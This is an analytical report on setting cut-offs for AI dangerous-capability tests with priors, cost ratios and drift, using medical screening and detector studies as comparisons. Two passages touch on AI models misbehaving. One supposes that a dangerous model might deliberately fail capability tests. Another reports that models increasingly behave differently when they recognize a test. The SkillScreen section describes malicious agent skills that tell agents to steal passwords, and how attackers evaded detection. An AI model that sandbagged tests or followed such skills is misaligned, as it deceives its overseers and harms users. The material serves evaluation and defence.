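METR had much greater access, including to extensive non-public data, for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If they had, this would be a labelled positive that did no harm, at a level of ability meant to give warning before the severe level.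 But METR called the crossing only plausible even after seeing the private data, so a developer could not yet use the case to calculate how often its warnings fail.

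## Stating the prior probability and the costs for an AI trigger

METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold. A reader could take "plausible" to mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance, and the best cut-off would be very different in each case. To set a cost-weighted cut-off, a developer has to state a prior probability that the new model has the dangerous ability and a cost ratio $L$ for the two errors.

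### Why a prior is not a prevalence

A clinic can learn how common a disease is by counting cases among its patients, because next year's patients will be much like this year's. A developer has a few dozen earlier models at most, and the next one will probably be more capable than all of them. If none of the last 20 models was dangerous, and models were like patients drawn from one population, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of such models are dangerous. But when capability is rising, the next model could be dangerous even if no earlier one was. The latest model's capability and the rate of improvement are therefore a better guide than the number of past models that were safe.

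A developer can estimate a prior in the same way. Suppose the developer thinks a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 100 on some scale of general ability, and the uncertainty in that estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points. A model at 80 then has a 2% chance of being dangerous. If the developer expects the next model to score 15 points higher, with a standard deviation of 8, that model has a 35% chance before anyone has tested it for the dangerous ability. The chance has risen roughly fifteenfold from one model to the next, whereas the prevalence of a disease rarely rises that much in a year.

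Nobody knows where the dangerous level lies on such a scale, so the prior is still a judgement. The developer must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the general score comes partly from biology questions, correct answers to those questions have already raised the prior, so a high score on a separate biology test is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

Models also inherit abilities from earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* describes a biology model "incrementally trained" from GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives no separate evaluation results for the model's abilities outside biology because it considers them comparable to those of GPT-5.5. Using descent as evidence in this way is reasonable. A new flagship model should usually have a higher prior than its predecessor. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, for example, found that a version of that model scored higher than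 every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four biology knowledge benchmarks.

### After a predecessor that could not be ruled out

In 2025 OpenAI treated a new product as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*. OpenAI's *GPT-5* reports the same decision for the company's next flagship model, again without definitive evidence. The designation later spread to cheaper models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* describes the first model in the Instant series to receive it, in May 2026. By July it applied to all three models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), including Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient.

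Probability theory supports passing on the precaution, at least between flagships. Suppose models rarely lose an ability from one generation to the next. Let $q$ be the probability that the predecessor was dangerous, given its test results, and $h$ the chance that one generation of progress carries a safe model over the capability threshold. The prior for the successor is then

$$q+(1-q)h$$

In the earlier rule-out example, a positive result raised the chance of danger from 10% to 16%. If $h$ is 10%, the successor's prior probability is 25%. A positive result on the same test raises that to 37%, and the third model's prior is then 43%. If the third model also tests positive, the developer should think it more likely than not that the model is dangerous, even though each result was weak evidence.

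That calculation treats each positive as new evidence, which probably gives repeated positives too much weight. A test that flags harmless models because it measures textbook knowledge will flag their successors for the same reason. If positives after the first add no evidence, the prior probabilities for the second, third and fourth models are 25%, 32% and 39%. The prior still rises because models keep improving, but later positives don't reduce the doubt that remained after the first.

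A negative result for the second model would be much stronger evidence, reducing its chance of being dangerous from 25% to 1.2%. But with $L$ at 100, safeguards are worthwhile whenever that chance is above 1/101, or just under 1%, so the developer should still keep them. One unresolved alarm can therefore justify safeguards for several generations. To remove them, the developer would need a better test or a reason to think the earlier alarm no longer applies to the new model, such as having kept dangerous biology out of its training data.

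Comparison with earlier models can also make developers less cautious. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes safety frameworks that compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people could do without AI. If each model adds only a little risk, every one of them can pass while the total risk becomes intolerable. In the cost ratio, this baseline makes a miss look less harmful, since an attacker could have used another model anyway. That may be true of a single release, but if all developers reason this way, each release will help justify the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers use different baselines, so two of them could state the same $L$ but mean different things.

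### How much evidence a clean test has to provide

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, uses the prior and the cost ratio to calculate how strong the evidence for releasing a model must be. Let $O_0$ be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. A test result multiplies these odds by $\Lambda$, the probability of that result from an unsafe model divided by its probability from an acceptable one. Releasing the model is the cheaper choice if the new odds are no more than $1/L$:

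$$O_0\Lambda \le \frac{1}{L}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Lambda \le \tau = \frac{1}{L\,O_0}$$

If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, $\tau$ is 0.01. The developer then needs a result at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one to release the model.

The paper applies this to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful outputs. It considers a run of $n$ independent trials without a single harmful output. If an unsafe model produces harm at a rate $p$ and an acceptable model at half that rate, the run gives

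$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Clean trials needed for $\tau$ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight test suites the paper examines has 2,100 prompts, enough only for the first row. The required numbers are large partly because the two models are so similar. Only 459 clean trials would be needed to distinguish an unsafe model with a 1% harm rate from one that never produces harmful outputs.

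The harm rate affects the number of trials much more than the prior or the cost ratio does. At a harm rate of 1%, raising $L$ from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of trials required, to about 1,830. With $L$ at 100, lowering the prior from 50% to 10% reduces the number to 478. People who disagree about $L$ by a factor of 100 could still roughly agree on how large a red-teaming exercise should be.

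Capability tests need a different calculation, because they measure whether a model can do something at all and not how often it produces harmful outputs. The two hypotheses become that the model has the ability and that it lacks it. If models with the ability pass a trial at a rate $q_1$, and models without it at a rate $q_0$, then $n$ failures in a row give

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

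Three failures are enough to reach a $\tau$ of 0.01 when the pass rates are 90% and 10%, but it takes twelve when they are 90% and 85%. Measuring $q_1$ requires a model known to have the ability, so the shortage of labelled positives affects this method too. If a dangerous model deliberately failed, the true $q_1$ would be lower than the developer thinks.

In Google's tests, for example, Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 simulated cyberattacks. Suppose dangerous models complete 20% of such attacks and harmless ones 2%, and that the outcomes are independent. The result gives a $\Lambda$ of 0.07. With $L$ at 100, it would justify forgoing stronger safeguards only if the prior was below about 12%. If dangerous models complete only 10% of the attacks, the prior would have to be below 3%.

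An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A model's many attempts at one challenge may not count as separate trials either. Trials of uplift instead measure how much people improve with a model's help, and the paper leaves open what formula would suit them.

### How far the cut-off moves

For a test with a graded score, the prior and the cost ratio determine the cut-off through the slope formula. The table uses the earlier example, in which harmless models score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 2. Each percentage is the share of harmless models flagged.

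| Prior probability | $L$ = 10 | $L$ = 100 | $L$ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.15 (1.6%) | 0.99 (16%) | −0.16 (56%) |
| 10% | 0.95 (17%) | −0.20 (58%) | −1.36 (91%) |
| 30% | 0.27 (39%) | −0.88 (81%) | −2.03 (98%) |

With a prior of 1% and an $L$ of 10, the best cut-off is 2.15, and the test misses more than half of dangerous models. With a prior of 30% and an $L$ of 1,000, the best cut-off is −2.03, and the test flags 98% of harmless models. Each tenfold increase in the product of $L$ and the prior odds lowers the cut-off by 1.15. Sensible people could choose either pair of values for a new model, so a developer could defend almost any cut-off by picking suitable ones.

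### When the test should not change the decision

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer asked when a doctor should test a patient at all. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two probabilities of disease between which testing makes sense. Below the lower one, the doctor should not treat, because the patient would probably be healthy even after a positive result. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because a negative result would leave too great a chance of disease. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give the formulas. In terms of sensitivity $S$, false-positive rate $F$ and cost ratio $L$, the two probabilities are

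$$p_{\text{lower}}=\frac{F}{F+SL}, \qquad p_{\text{upper}}=\frac{1-F}{(1-F)+(1-S)L}$$

In countries where malaria is endemic, for example, fever alone justifies treating a child if no test is available, because malaria can kill and treatment is fairly cheap (*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*). A test is worth its price only if the result could change the decision to treat.

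The range of disease probabilities in which testing makes sense depends heavily on how much harm delaying treatment would do. De Rooij and colleagues report estimates for hospital patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis of the lungs. For a stable patient, a common genetic test is useful if the probability of tuberculosis is between about 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient, who could die while untreated, the range is 0.08% to 23%.

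In the two-normal example, a cut-off of 1 gives a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16%. With $L$ at 100, the test should affect the decision only if the prior is between 0.2% and 5%. If $L$ is 1,000, the upper limit falls to 0.5%. A developer that believes a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous should then apply the safeguards whatever the test result.

The developer could lower the cut-off until a negative result was convincing, but it would gain little. With a prior of 30% and an $L$ of 1,000, using the test at its best cut-off reduces the expected cost by less than 1% compared with applying safeguards to every model without testing. That small gain depends on the lower tail of the dangerous models' scores, which the developer knows least about, and it disappears if the test is expensive or slow.

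Developers would still have reason to test, because a result that cannot change one decision may matter for another, such as whether the model needs the next level of protection. When OpenAI tested Astra for cyber capability, it had already rated the previous flagship High, so the important question was whether Astra was Critical.

### Should developers state the numbers?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation, for instance, uses a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. The paper recommends that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions while estimates of AI risk remain poor.

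Suppose a regulator decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by at most 0.05 percentage points. If 50 groups try each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the yearly chance of a successful attack without the model is also about 0.05%. The limit would then allow a model to double each group's chance, and the capability threshold would be the level of ability at which it does so. But if only 5 groups try each year, the limit would allow a model to multiply each group's chance by 11, and if 500 try, to raise it by only 10%. Probably nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows which number of groups is closest, and the agencies may not know either.

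A developer that sets a capability threshold by intuition faces the same uncertainty without showing it. Koessler and colleagues argue that stating a limit in advance helps prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for explicit estimates of the probability and magnitude of harm, and gives OpenAI's framework only 9% for its risk modelling method.

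Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, reach a similar conclusion from philosophy. Many philosophers of science hold that the evidence people should demand for a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaivanto and Steel accept this but show that the severity of mistakes cannot determine a cut-off without a base rate. They use a 1971 estimate that missing a case of tuberculosis is 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and a test on which the average scores of infected and healthy people differ by one standard deviation. At a prevalence of 0.05%, as in their US example, the best cut-off catches 14% of cases and flags 1.6% of healthy people. With the same 400-to-1 ratio but a prevalence of 0.87%, as in a Zambian province, the best cut-off catches 96% of cases and flags 78% of healthy people.

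Kaivanto and Steel's further claim that base rates are a much more powerful lever than costs is less convincing for AI. A tenfold change in the odds moves the cut-off as far as a tenfold change in $L$, and people probably disagree more about $L$. Priors of 1% and 50% differ by a factor of 99 in odds, while estimates of how much worse a pandemic is than a delayed product could easily differ by a factor of 10,000.

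Critics object that invented numbers make a guess look like a measurement. Kaivanto and Steel quote the philosopher Heather Douglas, who doubts that Bayesian methods have proved useful where "both likelihoods and priors are disputed". Both are disputed in AI capability tests. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest only a very broad plausible range, not a clear line. The polygraph committee rejected formal cost-benefit analysis for similar reasons.

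Numbers can also be easy to abuse. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates. In the two-normal example, with $L$ at 100, a developer that lowered its prior from 10% to 3% would raise the best cut-off from −0.20 to 0.44. If 10% was right, the developer would miss 5.9% of dangerous models instead of 1.4%, and no outsider could prove that 3% was wrong. Publishing the prior before the test results would at least prevent a developer from adjusting it afterwards to get the answer it wanted.

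The critics are right that a single prior and a single cost ratio would deserve little trust. But, as Swets and colleagues argued, leaving the numbers unstated only hides the assumptions behind the cut-off. A developer can state the numbers and acknowledge that they are uncertain.

### Ranges, implied costs and elicited trade-offs

The simplest approach is to check whether a decision changes across all the values that people find reasonable. Scurich, John and Burns built a spreadsheet to do this in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*. Aviation officials can vary the accuracy of a passenger risk score, the share of low-risk passengers and the relative cost of the errors, and see how the best cut-off changes.

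Suppose people agree only that a model's prior is between 10% and 30% and that $L$ is between 10 and 1,000. The best cut-off in the two-normal example could then be anywhere from −2.03 to 0.95. A model that scores above 0.95 should have safeguards under any of these assumptions, and 85% of dangerous models would score that high. But about 81% of harmless models would score between −2.03 and 0.95, where people could disagree about whether safeguards were needed. Only 2% would score low enough for everyone to agree that they needed none.

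Software engineers have a stricter method for systems that must not fail. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, consider every prior consistent with those beliefs, and accept the most pessimistic result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) mentions using it for new systems that seem to improve on the ones they replace. An AI model with improved capabilities is more worrying than its predecessor, so the predecessor's probability of danger would be a minimum for the new model. A maximum is difficult to defend, but without one the most pessimistic prior puts the probability of danger at 100%, and every model would need safeguards.

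Another option is to work backwards from a decision to how bad it implies a miss is compared with a false alarm, as with England's bowel screening cut-off. Anthropic was unsure of its judgement that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. If it put the chance of being wrong at 10%, then forgoing the next level of protection made sense only if a miss was less than nine times as bad as adding that protection unnecessarily. Anthropic could reply that its existing safeguards would prevent much of the harm, which would be a good reason for a low ratio. Kaivanto and Steel stress that such a calculation shows which values would justify a decision, whether or not anyone held them.

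Another method is to ask people directly for their trade-offs, but their answers depend on how the question is phrased. De Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors would not treat suspected tuberculosis if its probability was below a threshold of 20% to 50%, while calculations based on the harms of the disease and of treatment gave a threshold of 2% to 3%. The doctors' answers imply a cost ratio $L$ of 1 to 4, while the calculations imply one of about 32 to 49. One explanation is that doctors feel worse about a death caused by unnecessary treatment than about one caused by withholding it.

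Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, tried to get more considered answers through discussion. Groups of postgraduate students, most of them doctors, listed the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, then divided 100 points among them. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the probability above which the group would act. Four groups that considered treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis set thresholds between 50% and 53%. For a change of HIV treatment, one group set a threshold of 24% and another about 42%. When students in three of the tuberculosis groups judged individual patient descriptions, their answers implied a threshold of about 36%.

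The method would need to change for catastrophic risks. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the false alarm should get 0.1 points out of 100, and few people can judge such small shares. A panel could compare the errors in stages, for example by asking how many month-long delays would be as bad as one major cyberattack, and then how many such attacks would be as bad as a pandemic.

### Who bears each cost

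The public would suffer most of the harm from a missed dangerous model, while a developer's losses from a disaster are limited by what it owns. In a false alarm, the developer loses revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. Suppose a developer bears 2% of the harm from a miss and half of the harm from a false alarm. If the true $L$ is 1,000, the developer's own $L$ is 40, and it will want safeguards only when the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 2.4%, instead of 0.1%. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders bear both the benefits and the risks of AI systems but have little ability to scrutinize or contest the outcomes.

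False alarms also harm outsiders. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on Astra could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, and initially limited access for advanced security work to a small group of testers. If Astra had not been dangerous, the restrictions would have left some software flaws unfixed for longer without preventing any attacks. If voters would blame an official for a disaster but not for flaws that nobody found, the official might set $L$ too high.

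How much users lose from a false alarm also depends on what would have happened without the safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a user's review of the models' system card, discusses classifiers that might send about 5% of a person's ordinary queries to a weaker model. The reviewer found this acceptable because the realistic alternative was to use the weaker model for everything. The classifiers made users better off if Anthropic would not have released the stronger model without them, but worse off if the model was harmless and Anthropic could have released it without them.

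A developer therefore needs a separate cost ratio for each response. For example, the ratio for the internal monitoring that OpenAI introduced for Astra would differ from the ratio for cancelling the model's release.

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable, while Raman and colleagues want companies, governments and others to deliberate together. Either approach could produce a cost ratio, and technical experts from inside and outside the company could estimate the prior. Whoever sets the ratio would have to agree on it before a model triggers an alarm, because a release can follow soon after. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, 27 days after the company first said that it could not rule out the Critical level.

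## Whether a cut-off keeps its error rates as models change

A developer that had agreed on a prior and a cost ratio could calculate the best cut-off for the kind of models it had already tested. But its next model will have different training, and the developer may test it with different tools. The old cut-off keeps its error rates only if the scores of harmless and dangerous models follow the same distributions as before.

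Moving the cut-off can correct for some changes but not others. In the two-normal example, a cut-off of 1 catches 84% of dangerous models and flags 16% of harmless ones. Suppose more lenient marking adds 0.5 to every score. The same cut-off then catches 93% and flags 31%, and the developer can restore the old rates by raising it to 1.5. Suppose instead that harmless models gain a full point, because ordinary training has begun to cover the test material, while dangerous models score as before. The original cut-off then flags half of the harmless models, and the area under the ROC curve falls from 0.92 to 0.76. No new cut-off can restore the old rates, because the two groups now overlap more.

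### Severe cases and healthy controls

A test looks more accurate when researchers try it on people who are obviously ill and people who are obviously well. Doctors call this variation in accuracy between groups of patients the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate it with an invented test for bacterial infection. In one study, the test catches 97% of infections among 40 patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic, and wrongly flags 3% of 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic. In the general population, it catches 72% and wrongly flags 8%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with the relevant symptoms are infected, 78% of positive results would be correct at the hospital study's error rates, but only 50% at the general population's.

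The test makes most of its errors on borderline cases, and the hospital study included few of them. The usual rule that sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence therefore does not always hold. Where a disease is rarer, a larger share of the people who have it may be borderline cases, which lowers sensitivity. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and accuracy.

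An AI developer that estimates its false-positive rate from much weaker models is using a comparison group like the orthopaedic patients. The models it worries about are close to the capability threshold, where the test will probably produce more false positives and more false negatives. Using human experts as stand-ins for dangerous models could cause a similar problem, since an expert may be easier to detect than a model that has only just become dangerous. The National Research Council treated the polygraph's accuracy as a property of the test under specific conditions and with specific people.

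### Mammography software and new machines

In late 2023 two London breast screening services ran Google's mammography AI alongside their radiologists, without letting it affect anyone's care. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cut-offs, which had been set using scans from around 2016, were too low. At one service the software flagged 11.3% of women, while the first radiologist to read each scan flagged 3.8%. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%.

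The software could still distinguish cancers from healthy tissue, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98 on both the old and the new scans, but its scores had shifted. New equipment was probably one cause of the shift. Even in the older data, the software flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine from one manufacturer, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

After two weeks, Kelly and colleagues raised the cut-offs. They did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a substitute and aimed to keep it within two percentage points of the radiologists' rate. It fell to 6.7% at one service, which met the target, and to 10% at the other, which was still about twice the radiologists' rate.

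A new cut-off helps more on some machines than on others. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms. They used the Youden index to choose a single cut-off of 23 for three kinds of machine. With that cut-off, the AI caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machines, where its scores were much lower. Separate cut-offs of 37, 30 and 16 raised the Philips figure to 77.1%, still well below the others. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 35 cancers, and it is probably too high because the team chose and evaluated the cut-offs on the same scans.

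### New language models and detectors of AI-written text

Two studies from October 2026 fixed cut-offs in advance and measured what happened when the cases changed. One, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026), concerns software that scientific journals use to detect AI-written text. Nakajima and Mizuno took 4,000 abstracts published before ChatGPT existed and had each one rewritten by 23 language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, released between June 2023 and August 2026. They trained detectors to distinguish the rewrites from the originals, and set each cut-off to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

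Detectors trained on a model's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them. But journals may receive text from a new model before anyone has trained a detector on it, so Nakajima and Mizuno also trained detectors only on earlier models from the same company. These caught at least 85% of rewrites by 18 of the 20 models that had predecessors, but only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer. The same method had caught 99.2% of rewrites by Llama 4, Meta's previous model in the study, so good results over several generations were poor evidence of how well the method would work on the next one.

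The false-positive rate stayed near 1%, partly because all the human abstracts came from the same journal and the same decade. A journal that checked only its false-positive rate would have noticed nothing wrong. If it saw fewer positives, it might have concluded that authors were using AI less.

Covering more models reduced the misses, but at a price. The next table compares ways of screening for Muse-Glimmer.

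| Screen | Muse-Glimmer rewrites caught | Human abstracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on Meta's earlier models | 3.8% | about 1% |
| Detector trained on Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% | about 1% |
| 23 detectors, one per model, with any of them able to flag | 98.6% | 11.9% |
| One detector trained on a mix of all 23 models | 66.2% | 0.8% |
| Pangram, a commercial detector | 20.2% | 0.02% |

Each of the 23 separate detectors adds its own false alarms. Setting their cut-offs jointly brings the overall false-positive rate back to about 1%, but the detectors together then miss one in six Muse-Glimmer rewrites. Pangram's makers seem to have chosen a very strict cut-off. Pangram flagged one human abstract in 5,000, but its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

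The study covers abstracts from a single journal, and most of its detectors are of one type. But a much simpler detector based on word frequencies failed at the same points, so a quirk of the software is unlikely to explain the failures.

### Malicious add-ons from new sources

The other study concerns agent skills, which are files of instructions that give an AI agent a new ability. A malicious skill might tell the agent to steal passwords. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to score skills by how malicious they seem. They chose cut-offs that caught 99% of malicious skills in a validation set, then kept those cut-offs fixed while testing on skills the model had not seen. They repeated this with several training runs, so the table gives ranges.

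| Test data | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged in validation | Harmless skills flagged in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New families of attack, familiar sources | 98.7–99.1% | 20–28% | 20–24% |
| Skills from new sources | 98.9–99.6% | 8–11% | 56–64% |

The cut-offs held up well against new attacks. On skills from new sources, they still caught about 99% of malicious skills but flagged around six times as many harmless ones as in validation. The validation set was a poor guide to false alarms because 165 of its 169 harmless skills came from a single collection. The new harmless skills included many descriptions of security tools, and 90 built from a template whose harmless and malicious versions differed only in their commands. SkillScreen flagged every version, harmless or malicious.

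Recalibrating on the new data would have achieved little, because catching 99% of malicious skills still meant flagging about half of the harmless ones. Attackers could also deliberately reduce the detection rate. When Huang and colleagues moved the commands of malicious skills into a separate script and made the remaining text sound innocent, detection at a fixed cut-off fell from 99.8% to 87.0%.

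One screen missed more cases because new language models changed the positives, while the other raised more false alarms because new collections of skills changed the negatives. People reviewing flagged skills would soon notice the extra work, but journal editors would have no similar sign that misses had risen. A new generation of AI models could change both the positives and the negatives at once.

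### How capability tests drift

A capability test saturates when most new models score near its maximum, as Google's 12 hard cyber challenges nearly did with Gemini 3 Pro. Harmless models then exceed the cut-off along with dangerous ones, and the developer has little or no room to raise it. Developers usually retire the test and write a harder one, but nobody knows the new test's error rates, and the old test's record does not apply to it.

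Some tests saturate faster than others. In biology, Anterola and colleagues describe long-form questions as partly saturated for a 2024 model, whereas scores on tests of tacit knowledge and biological design were still rising in 2026. A developer can rely more on the unsaturated tests, but new tests often have the least evidence supporting their cut-offs, as with OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology.

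A released model's score can also rise without any change to the model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of one type of software flaw in a benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and instructions that let it use tools and work in steps), it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several. With a cut-off of 50%, the model would have gone from a clear negative to a clear positive.

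That example is old, and newer models may depend less on scaffolding. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computing power to produce an answer. A score therefore describes a model together with its tools, instructions and number of attempts, and a cut-off is valid only for that combination.

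A model that the developer correctly judged harmless can become dangerous if attackers develop better tools after its release. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a model's minimum ability but never its maximum. They accept that, for misuse, testers only have to get more out of a model than attackers can. That is possible in principle, especially if attackers cannot obtain the model's weights, but testers would have to stay ahead for as long as people use the model.

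Test tasks can also become less representative of the threat. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a set will probably do about as well on similar questions, but real attacks are not limited to such questions. As companies repair old software flaws and attackers change their methods, success on a fixed set of flaws predicts success in a real attack less well. A developer might then get more false alarms from models that are good only at the test tasks, and more misses if attackers use a method the tasks leave out. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common.

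### A model of late detection

In 2024 there was already a mathematical account of how ageing tests delay warnings. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale and call the true level of the most capable model $y_t$. Each test looks for one level of danger, and no test gives a false positive. The estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test has detected, so it can only be correct or too low. If the tests around level $u$ detect danger at a rate $r(u)$, then

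$$P(\hat y\le y)=\exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

The integral adds up the testing between $y$ and the true level. More testing in that range makes it less likely that every test there has failed to detect the danger.

If the rate is a constant $k$, the estimate is too low by about $1/k$ on average, once models are well above the bottom of the scale. The chance of having noticed that models have crossed a threshold $y^*$ is

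$$1-e^{-k(y_t-y^*)}$$

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and a strong and a weak set of tests. The results they report correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5. If danger rises by one level per period, the strong tests detect the crossing after 0.5 periods on average and the weak ones after 1.5. The next table gives the chance that the crossing is still undetected when models reach level 10.

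| Detection rate above level 6 | Strong tests | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same as below level 6 | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Only 0.1 | 9% | 41% |

The second row represents a developer with good tests for current abilities but few for future ones. Beyond level 6, the estimate falls further and further below the true danger, so progress could appear to slow when it had not. If the threshold also lies in the poorly tested range, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

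By the same formula, the alert threshold must be $\ln(20)/k$, or about $3/k$, below $y^*$ to give a 95% chance of an alert before models reach $y^*$. With constant rates, this safety margin is 1.5 levels for the strong tests and 6 levels for the weak tests, which is more than the distance from the bottom of the scale to $y^*$.

Bova and colleagues argue against testing only near the threshold, because a developer would not see danger rising towards it and might be unprepared when it arrived. They recommend splitting the testing budget between abilities near the current frontier and more severe ones. They also warn that developers under deadline pressure may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then design new tests to justify the dismissal.

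Because the model assumes there are no false alarms, it cannot be used to weigh them against misses. Bova and colleagues say that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they found it hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations by Apollo Research and METR. They designed it for other researchers to insert into models of competition between AI developers. The test results that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published since then do not include the detection rates it needs. It is still useful as an early explanation of why warnings come late, but a developer could not use it to set a cut-off.

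### What recalibration could use

Drift is manageable in medicine. The London study corrected its cut-offs within weeks, and the Dutch bowel screening programme changed its own within a year. AI developers can argue that they too test each major model, keep a safety margin and revise their cut-offs. This is a strong argument that cut-offs remain useful despite drift, but each of these methods depends on information that is harder to get for AI.

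Shah and colleagues note that developers cannot run evaluations constantly, so they leave a buffer between tests, measured in months or in "effective compute", the computing power used for training, adjusted for better methods. A buffer in months depends on progress keeping its expected pace. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month buffer lasts only three. A buffer in training compute can fail to account for a gain like GPT-4 Turbo's, which required no further training. Developers would therefore need to test new models and also retest released ones when tools improve.

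Recalibration also requires a reference to compare the scores with. The London researchers could use the recall rate because radiologists were reading the same scans, and because cancer does not suddenly become several times as common. If an AI developer kept the share of flagged models constant, it would raise its cut-off as more models became dangerous. When Google recalibrated its alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction, it had to rely on its own analysis of the likely harm.

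Developers could also borrow radiology's practice of measuring the same object repeatedly. British breast screening services regularly image a phantom, an artificial test object, to check their machines. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, used these images to look for differences in settings that might affect AI software. Because the phantoms are all of the same kind, differences between images are more likely to come from the machines.

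Old AI models could serve as phantoms, the standard objects used to check scanners. If a stored model scored 40 last year and scores 55 with this year's tools, the tools added 15 points. If attackers could use the same tools, the model has become more useful to them and the cut-off should stay the same. If the gain comes only from more generous marking, the developer should raise the cut-off. Running several old models on both a retired test and its replacement would also show which new score matches the old cut-off. This comparison fails if the new test is so hard that every old model scores zero, as Gemini 3 Pro did on Google's 13 newer cyber challenges.

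Another option is to look for signs that an old cut-off no longer applies. In the study of AI-written abstracts, the detectors did worst on the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their nearest predecessors'. Journals could measure that difference as soon as they had samples of a new model's writing. AI developers could similarly check whether a new model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across many tests is unusual. An unusual pattern would be a reason for a deeper assessment, but would not show whether the cut-off should be higher or lower.

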